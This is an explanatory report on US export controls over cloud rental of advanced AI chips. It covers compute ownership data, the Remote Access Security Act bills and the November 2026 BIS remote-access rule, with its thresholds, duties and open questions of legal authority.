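# Regulating US cloud providers to control frontier AI compute, and the costs of relying on American technology

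## Who owns AI compute and who rents it

Cloud compute is computing power that customers rent over a network from the chips' operator. Businesses have rented ordinary servers this way for about twenty years. AI developers now rent specialised AI chips on a far larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very few of the chips they use. Companies headquartered in the United States own most of the world's supply of these chips.

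If developers of powerful AI have to rent computing power from a few American companies, the US government could require those companies to identify their customers, monitor them, or refuse to serve some of them. Supporters see this as a practical way to supervise AI and keep rival states from using advanced chips. Opponents expect foreign customers to look for suppliers that the US government cannot control. US law left such rentals almost unregulated until 19 November 2026, when a rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian technology, issued the rule.

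A cloud provider rents out computing power. The industry calls the largest data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta) hyperscalers, although Meta has no cloud business. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time.

### What a frontier training run needs

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets these parameters. The computer predicts what comes next in a batch of text, measures its error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this batch by batch through trillions of words.

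Meta reports that training Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip at the time, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so a single chip would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used 16,000 of them, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates developers' computing power. At the same rate per chip, 16,000 chips would have needed about ten weeks.

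The chips also have to work as one machine. At two bytes each, 405 billion parameters fill about 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so engineers must split the model across many chips. The chips must pool their corrections after each training step before starting the next, so a slow connection leaves thousands of expensive processors idle. Developers therefore prefer chips in one building or on one campus, joined by very fast cables. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues for regulation partly on the grounds that nobody can buy or run tens of thousands of such chips without being noticed.

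Clusters have since grown, and by the end of 2025 Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis that SpaceX now owns, held about 230,000 chips. A single training run may use only part of a cluster. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest run it disclosed the following year used 32,000. Headline training runs also don't account for most of the compute a developer needs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half for inference, which means running finished models for users.

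Companies rent AI compute partly because buying it is expensive, and a cluster pays for itself only if it stays busy. Renting also leaves the provider to borrow the money and wait for electricity. CoreWeave carries about $50 billion of debt, and Microsoft dropped a deal with another neocloud, Nscale, after delays pushed the site's power supply into the 2030s, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026). At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 H100s cost about $350 million a year. Customers also give up some flexibility, since analysts describe five-year contracts as typical for large deals, rather than the hourly billing that "the cloud" suggests.

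### From the order to the running job

Cloud services come in three main forms. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and installs its own software on them. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the operating system and programming tools, and the customer supplies code and data. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished program that people use online, such as a chatbot. A company can be both a customer and a provider. For example, OpenAI rents machines from Oracle and sells ChatGPT as finished software. Frontier developers mostly train their models on IaaS because they want control of every layer of software. IaaS providers also have the least reason to look at what their customers are doing.

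A start-up might want to rent 2,000 chips for three months, and some sellers would ask it questions when it placed the order. The form in *Export-compliance KYC*, from Edgevana, a seller of high-performance compute, takes about 15 minutes. KYC stands for "know your customer", a duty to establish who a customer is that banks have had for decades. The form covers the buyer's legal entity and registered address, anyone who owns 25 per cent or more, the hardware, the data centre and the end use, and someone with legal authority has to sign it. Customers supply this information themselves, so its value depends on how thoroughly the seller checks it.

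Once the provider accepts the order, it sets aside machines, joins them into a private network and issues login keys. The customer copies in its data and code and starts the job, and the provider meters its use from then on. Heim and Egan pointed out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a comment to the US government on export controls, that ordinary billing already lets a provider monitor and control how much compute each customer uses. The provider knows how many chips the customer has, what type they are, when the customer has them, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. The traffic helps show what a cluster is being used for, because one that serves users exchanges data with the outside world all day, while one that trains a model reads mostly from local storage.

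A provider does not ordinarily see a customer's data, code or resulting model. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly for privacy, but that they have the technical means to do so. Because the provider keeps the machines, it can stop a job within minutes by cancelling the customer's keys or shutting down the servers. A chip manufacturer cannot do this once it has sold and shipped a chip.

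Cloud providers see a smaller share of the computing done by their largest customers. Anthropic has written its own software layer to spread work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays *Fortune*'s reading of the company's share prospectus. Each provider measures only the part that runs on its own machines.

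### Counting chips of different kinds

AI chips differ too much in performance for a simple count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset, divides the number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, which Google designs for itself, performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

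Export law uses a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates for each chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform each second, the 2 counts the two operations in each step, and the bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so its TPP barely changes. This result is consistent with Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), which gives the per-country quota in an export rule that never took effect as 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

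Both units come from specification sheets and leave out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which matter a great deal in training. They are better for roughly estimating the world's stock of AI compute than for comparing two clusters.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s, mostly in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and the compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Estimates of the rented compute vary more than tenfold.

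King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, used the same data to estimate that American cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to the end of 2025, or 80 per cent. That estimate includes the buyers Epoch AI could only label "Other", and the data do not establish that all of them are American or that all of them rent out chips. A stricter count starts with the hyperscalers' 71 per cent and subtracts Meta's share of roughly 10 per cent, which leaves about 12 million for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, before counting CoreWeave and the smaller American neoclouds. The true figure is probably between 12 and 16 million, a large majority either way.

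Much of that stock is not available to rent. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. That share also runs Google's own Gemini models for corporate customers. King estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent worldwide.

### Which laboratories rent

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives ranges for the compute that the five largest frontier developers were using in December 2025. The ranges are wide because only OpenAI has published its capacity over time, and even that was in gigawatts of electricity.

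| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use, median (90% range) | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Mainly Amazon and Google; from 2026 also SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Mostly Meta, its parent |
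| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Mostly SpaceX, its parent |

The five together account for about 6 million chips, less than a third of all those sold. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly everything, account for about 3 million. A rule on renting compute to other companies would therefore reach those two directly but largely miss the other three, unless it also covered companies' use of their own machines. It would also affect many customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

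During 2026 the distinction between companies that own AI compute and companies that rent it became less clear. In May SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October. Meta has signed deals to rent compute from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and the Amsterdam company Nebius, and may start renting out its own capacity.

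Google, Meta and SpaceX build data centres for their own laboratories. Laboratories that rent compute have begun to announce infrastructure of their own, but most of it turns out to be leased too. Anthropic (2025) announced $50 billion of custom-built data centres in Texas and New York with a partner, Fluidstack. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that two investors, Macquarie and GIC, will own and fund a later group of sites while Anthropic pays rent. Even the chips may belong to a third party. In a $63 billion deal of October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. OpenAI's equivalent programme, Stargate, had one working campus when Epoch AI wrote about it in September,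 and that campus belonged to Oracle.

These deals make it harder to write a rule for cloud providers. Amazon is clearly the provider when it rents machines to Anthropic. But when a financing company owns the chips, a property investor owns the building and the developer directs the work, it is much less clear who the provider is, or whether there is one.

### Where the chips stand

A chip's location matters as well as its owner, because the location determines which country's police and courts can reach it. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first world map of chips by location. In October 2023 they used the websites of six large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, to list every cloud region (a cluster of data centres that customers can choose by location) and the Nvidia chips offered there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and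 AI chips in 30 of those countries.

They grouped countries by the best chip available. The United States, China and 15 others, which they called the Compute North, offered the A100 or H100, both suitable for training. Only the United States and the Netherlands offered the H100. All the countries in this group were rich except China and India. Thirteen more, the Compute South, had only the V100 from 2017, which was good enough to run models but slow for training them. Everywhere else was the Compute Desert.

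The map counted regions rather than chips, so it gave a site with a few dozen processors the same weight as one with thousands. It also left out Google's own chips, private clusters and the neoclouds. The map is now out of date as well. In 2023 Indonesia was in the Compute South, with nothing newer than the V100. By November 2025 a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's then-leading Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Tan.

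### Watching and cutting off

The theory behind much of this debate comes from "Weaponized Interdependence," a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argued that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state gains power over everyone who has to pass through a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and institutions able to use that authority. Policy writers call such a hub a chokepoint.

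Farrell and Newman distinguished two powers that a state can gain from a hub. They called the power to see what others are doing the panopticon effect, and the power to shut others out the chokepoint effect. Their best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

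Cloud providers have more power to exclude customers than to monitor them. A provider can cut off a customer completely and immediately, provided it knows which one to cut off. But it ordinarily sees only how much computing a customer uses and what the customer entered on a form. The reverse was true of SWIFT, which had detailed information from the start because every message named the parties and the amount.

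Banks also had no alternative to SWIFT, whereas AI developers have alternatives to US cloud providers. A developer with enough money can buy its own chips, as xAI did, or rent from a company outside the United States, such as Nebius. A developer in China can use Huawei's chips, which in 2025 overtook Nvidia's as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Of these options, only Huawei's chips avoid American hardware, because xAI and Nebius both built on Nvidia chips. The US government can therefore reach more AI developers by controlling chips than by regulating the companies that rent them out.

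## What US law requires of cloud providers

Congress and BIS wrote American export law for things that cross borders, such as machines, software and blueprints. A cloud customer receives none of these, because it sends data to chips that stay where they are and gets results back. BIS therefore long held that a provider could rent out computing power without an export licence, even to a company that could not lawfully buy the hardware. The rule of November 2026 changed this for data centres abroad but not for those in the United States.

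### What brings compute under US law

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether the EAR or another US law covers a cluster of chips can depend on where the data centre is, where the provider is headquartered, and whose technology is in the chips.

Every item inside the United States is subject to the EAR, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. This has little practical effect on a chip that stays in Virginia, because BIS licenses exports. Location matters more under other laws, because an American court can order a data centre in the United States to hand over records or stop a service, whoever owns it.

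An American provider must also follow US law when it operates abroad. Sanctions law, for example, bars it from serving people and firms that the Treasury has blocked, wherever its servers are. The 2018 Act lets the president restrict certain activities by Americans as well as the movement of goods.

The US government's broadest authority comes through American technology. The EAR cover American items anywhere in the world, foreign products with enough American content, and some foreign products made with American technology or software (the foreign direct product rule). Although a Taiwanese company manufactures most of Nvidia's chips, Nvidia designs them in California, so they remain under US law after Nebius installs them in Europe or a Malaysian firm builds them into a server. At least in principle, BIS can regulate what a wholly foreign provider does with them.

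### Why BIS did not treat renting as exporting

In 2009, BIS advised that someone who supplies computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). This was an advisory opinion, a formal answer to a company's question about how the rules apply. For example, a developer in Shanghai might rent machines in Singapore to train a model. The provider ships no chip and hands over no software or technical knowledge. The developer uploads its own data and later downloads its own model, and if that download is an export, the developer is the exporter.

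Two later opinions built on this one. Showing restricted technology to a foreigner inside the United States normally counts as an export to that person's country. In 2011, however, BIS decided that a provider needed no licence for foreign engineers who might see customers' restricted data while maintaining its machines, because the provider was not the exporter of that data. In 2014 BIS found that letting people use a program online, without downloading it, was not an export of the program. Latham & Watkins credit that opinion with allowing the online software industry to grow without treating each customer's use as a possible export. They also note that BIS tied all three opinions to particular facts and never meant them as complete rules for the cloud.

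The opinions became more important after October 2022, when BIS began to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later it closed an obvious loophole by requiring a licence to send the chips to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. A Chinese company could no longer buy H100s for its Singapore subsidiary, but it could still rent them from a data centre in a third country (third-country rental) or in the United States (US-soil rental).

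Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of America's most advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The article attributes much of the rise to data centres that served customers in China, but adds that some chips were probably smuggled into the country.

### Attempts to close the gap before November 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer whose purchase could be used to train a large AI model capable of malicious cyber activity. These duties depended on the provider being American, so they would have covered the rental of computers in the United States. They would not have stopped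 a Chinese developer from renting, but Commerce could later have restricted the accounts of particular people or countries.

The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 2021 was the basis for identity checks. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 was the basis for reports on AI training until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Commerce stopped taking comments in April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. Providers that ask customers about ownership and end use, as Edgevana does, are therefore not doing so under a general federal rule on cloud customers.

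A year after the proposal, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have controlled advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights (trained parameters) of certain advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish them. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the destination. A buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, a year without a licence. Larger allocations would have come with security conditions and checks on customers.

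The control on weights would also have limited cloud training for Chinese customers, because those customers take the trained model back to China. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morgan Lewis warned companies in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that a later administration could begin enforcing the rule. The firm also found that officials were imposing many of the same customer checks case by case, as conditions for approving large chip exports.

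Those checks also appeared in the terms for selling chips to China. A BIS rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) lets exporters apply for licences to ship certain chips there. One condition is that the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. BIS used this method of attaching rental conditions to chip sales much more widely in November.

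### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress wanted to give BIS direct power over renting. The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced their own version in December 2025, which went to the Senate Banking Committee. Neither version had become law when BIS issued its rule in November.

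Both bills would let BIS control "remote access" under the 2018 Act, as it already does exports, reexports and transfers. Neither would prohibit any particular rental. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which chips, customers and uses need a licence. The House text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) and the comparison in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, show that the bills differ in how much power they would give BIS.

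| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Access to what | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which specifies sensitive goods, software and technology |
| By what means | Any network connection, including a cloud service | IaaS only |
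| What risk | Use that Commerce decides could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy | Uses such as training models that help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance |

The House bill applies to "a foreign person", with no list of countries, so it would let BIS regulate a German company's use of American cloud services if Commerce judged the use dangerous enough. The Senate bill covers only access by people from a short list of hostile countries. During the House debate, Representative Baumgartner of Washington mistakenly described the House bill as having that limit.

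The Senate version is also too narrow, according to IAPS, because it omits managed platforms (PaaS). The bill would cover a company that rents bare machines to train a model, but not one that trains the same model on a managed platform. IAPS recommends adding PaaS while keeping the bill limited to items on the control list.

The House bill appears to go further by covering finished software, which would give BIS clear authority over foreign access to American AI models. Commerce had to rely on older military-intelligence controls when it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

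Either bill would also allow BIS to regulate the rental of machines located in the US. The House text defines remote access as reaching an item over a network from a different location, which would include a developer in Shanghai logging in to a machine in Virginia.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

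The full text of the rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout, following a presidential order. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Its main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, covers advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. A supplier needs a licence to send these to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary counts.

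BIS will decide rental applications case by case. By contrast, it presumes that it will refuse most licences to ship advanced chips directly to D:5 countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The rule therefore gives BIS room to approve a rental where it would normally refuse a sale.

### The threshold in chips

BIS does not convert the 12,000,000 TPP limit into a number of chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* makes the same calculation for newer chips.

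| Hardware | Approximate TPP each | Number that exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This threshold is small by the standards of frontier training. At the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3 405B, 758 H100s would take about four years to train that model. The roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech was using in Indonesia come to nearly seven times the threshold if they were B200s. The Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance was more than twice as high, and it applied to each buyer's annual purchases, whereas the new threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese and other covered companies can use at one time.

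WilmerHale read the limit as applying to all covered companies at a data centre combined, so eight Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed it. A company's use of 800 H100s counts the same whether it lasts a week or five years. The size of the data centre doesn't matter under this section, so a site with 50,000 chips stays below the limit if it rents only 700 H100s to Chinese customers.

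BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", so operators cannot avoid the limit just by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. Linked data centres are sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system, and a digital connection is enough to link them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

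Because the definition depends on how the sites are connected, there may be a way around the limit. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators would seem to stay below the threshold at each. The connections between those chips would be too slow to train one large model well, but the chips could still run finished models for users.

### What suppliers have to know

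The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use, so a supplier cannot protect itself by deliberately not checking. BIS expects a company that sells servers to a foreign data centre to collect evidence of the centre's customer checks. Those checks must establish whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

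BIS has thus made chip suppliers responsible for much of the checking. A foreign data centre that will not identify its customers risks losing its supply of new chips, even if no American official ever visits it. Suppliers have to judge their customers' customers, whose owners may be hidden behind other companies.

The control also applies to computing power that reaches a Chinese company through someone else, because the licence requirement covers access provided "to or for" a listed company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS applies this to customers from unlisted countries that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. An Indonesian start-up with no Chinese owners could therefore bring the data centre it uses under the rule by training a model for a client in Shenzhen. To detect this, the data centre would have to know who the start-up's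 clients are, as well as its shareholders.

BIS can also notify a supplier in writing that specified items need a licence for a particular recipient or destination. The requirement then applies regardless of what the supplier already knew. Export lawyers call the rule that allows this an "is informed" provision.

### Chips already in place

A data centre might have no Chinese customers when it installs its chips and sign one a year later. BIS counts such a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", for which it can require a licence. The operator must then apply, even if another company imported the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn each recipient of this requirement.

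Adding foreign parts does not remove the duty. Some foreign products are not subject to the EAR because only a small share of their value is American, but a company that knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on that allowance for these chips.

BIS requires data centres that were already serving listed companies before the rule came out to obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An application still under review on that date may not be enough. The requirement applies to centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power. BIS does not define that phrase here, but A&O Shearman think it reasonable to assume the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. In early December 2026 the deadline had not yet passed, so BIS had not shown how it would treat operators that miss it.

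BIS makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services and content. A Chinese online retailer can rent thousands of H100s abroad to decide which shoes to show a shopper, provided the supplier files a report with BIS. The company must have designed the system only for such work and must use it only for that. The exception does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, so the retailer could not run a shopping chatbot on those chips, even when they would otherwise sit idle.

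### Five countries with an additional licence

A separate part of the rule applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass chips on to prohibited users. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to these countries for any purpose and in any quantity. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports.

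Recipients with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no such licence, as long as the supplier reports to BIS each month. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for the BIS approval that a Malaysian competitor needs. The monthly reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to an account of the rule in the National Law Review (2026).

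That exemption doesn't extend to section 744.24, where WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run. If Microsoft rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, it would need a licence for that use, as would a Malaysian competitor. The main control is tied to the chips, so a Dutch, Japanese or Emirati company that rents out Nvidia hardware has the same duties as an American one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes this as a further expansion of export control, in which the need for a licence depends on the services provided with an item.

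The following hypothetical cases apply the rule to a Chinese company that rents chips. In each case, Chinese customers use less than half of the site's computing power unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Rental | What the export rules require |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian company in Malaysia | A licence for the destination and a licence for the use |
| 1,000 H100s from an American company in Malaysia | A licence for the use; monthly reports instead of a licence for the destination |
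| 1,000 H100s from a Dutch company in Finland | A licence for the use |
| 500 H100s from a Dutch company in Finland | No licence under the new threshold |
| 500 H100s that make up most of a Finnish data centre | A licence, on BIS's reading of its 2023 rule |
| 1,000 H100s in Finland, only for recommending products | No licence, but a report to BIS |
| 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No licence |

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own advanced chips and have a foreign factory make them. BIS removed some of the ways factories could show that such chips fell outside its controls.

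### Rentals inside the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States, although BIS applies it to data centres "wherever located". Suppliers need a licence only to export chips from the United States, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. A company that buys chips from Nvidia and installs them in Texas does none of these things. BIS also refers to the "foreign data center" in its notes on the rule and to data centres outside the United States in its introduction. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* concludes that the rule does not by its terms cover computing power rented from a facility in the United States.

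A Chinese developer that loses access to 1,000 H100s in Johor can therefore try to rent 1,000 in Virginia. The new rule will not require the provider to seek a licence for that rental, and the rule's ownership checks will not apply, though sanctions and other restrictions on particular users and military uses still will. This distinction makes more sense as a matter of legal authority than of national security. BIS can regulate a foreign data centre by regulating the chips shipped to it, but it has no shipment to license when the chips stay in the US. Yet Washington has more practical control over a data centre in Virginia than over one in Malaysia.

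### Whether BIS has the authority

The strongest legal argument for the rule is that BIS is still regulating the export of chips. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with a product. For example, a supplier may need a licence to ship a machine tool to a missile factory but not to a car factory. Most of section 744.24 works the same way. BIS considers a foreign data centre's customers when it decides whether to allow the export of chips to that data centre.

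BIS's authority over chips that are already installed is less certain. When a data centre in Malaysia signs a Chinese customer, the chips don't move and the data centre keeps possession of them. BIS therefore has to treat the new contract as a transfer, which closely resembles regulating the rental service itself. The 90-day deadline is even harder to explain as an export control, because it applies to operators who may have changed nothing since their chips arrived. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the required licence would lift. If none applies, an operator that continues without a licence has broken no rule, though BIS could still refuse it new chips.

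The agency's own record also counts against it. According to WilmerHale, BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the new power. Senator McCormick argued for his bill on the grounds that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access, and supporters in the House made the same point in January. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it already has. The rule also conflicts less with the 2009 opinion than it first seems to, because BIS can restrict the earlier sale of the chips and still hold, as it did then, that a provider does not export anything by selling computing time.

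In its introduction to the rule, BIS also argues that the 2023 restriction on exports "for an entity" in China already covered some rentals. On this reading, a supplier needed a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. The restriction has no 12,000,000 TPP minimum, so it could apply to a small site with one main customer. BIS advises companies that broke the restriction, as BIS now interprets it, to report themselves.

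That reading is hard to reconcile with what officials and lawmakers had been saying. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), writes that US export controls did not stop data centres from providing such access before November 2026. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". BIS could reply that its opinions concerned rental services, while the 2023 rule concerned shipments of chips on a Chinese company's behalf. But a supplier who read those opinions in 2024 had little reason to expect that a data centre's largest tenant could make a completed sale unlawful.

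A court may not settle the matter soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency's rules, so a company might have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether, or wait to be prosecuted or fined and raise the point in its defence. Many suppliers will probably comply in the meantime because they depend on BIS for other licences.

Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing either version of the Remote Access Security Act, which would also allow controls on US-soil rental. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then must be reintroduced. Legislators often attach chip measures that cannot pass on their own to the annual defence authorisation bill, which is still pending in December 2026, but this does not reliably work. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American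 buyers priority for advanced chips, to its version of the defence bill, and negotiators dropped it from the final text.

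## The case for regulating cloud providers

People who want Washington to regulate cloud providers usually have two main aims. One is to keep computing power away from China and other rival states, which calls for rules about customers from those countries. The other is for the government to know who is training potentially dangerous AI and be able to stop them, which calls for rules about every large customer, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Many supporters have both aims and present them together, but a law that serves one may do nothing for the other.

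### Selling a chip and renting it out

Representative Lawler, who sponsored the House's Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rental the "weakest link" in US export controls, as Tan reports. The US government bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies because it expects the computing power to help China's armed forces and intelligence services. A Chinese developer that rents the same chips in Malaysia gets the same computing power, so on this view, anyone who accepts the reason for the sales ban should also oppose the rental.

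John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made the same argument when he welcomed the November 2026 rule as a sign that America was serious about "closing dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years", according to the American broadcaster VOA. BIS also makes this argument, calling the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

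The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three co-signers set out the case more fully in a letter to Senate leaders in February. Their main example is Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. US law barred Tencent from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it legally arranged to use 15,000 of them through a Japanese provider, Datasection. Another Chinese company, iFlytek, used banned Nvidia chips through cloud services even though the US government had sanctioned it over human rights abuses.

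The signatories then connect such rentals to the Chinese army. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, China adapts commercial technology for military use. Georgetown University researchers reviewed thousands of the army's AI-related contracts and found that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state owners. A control aimed only at military customers would therefore miss most of these suppliers.

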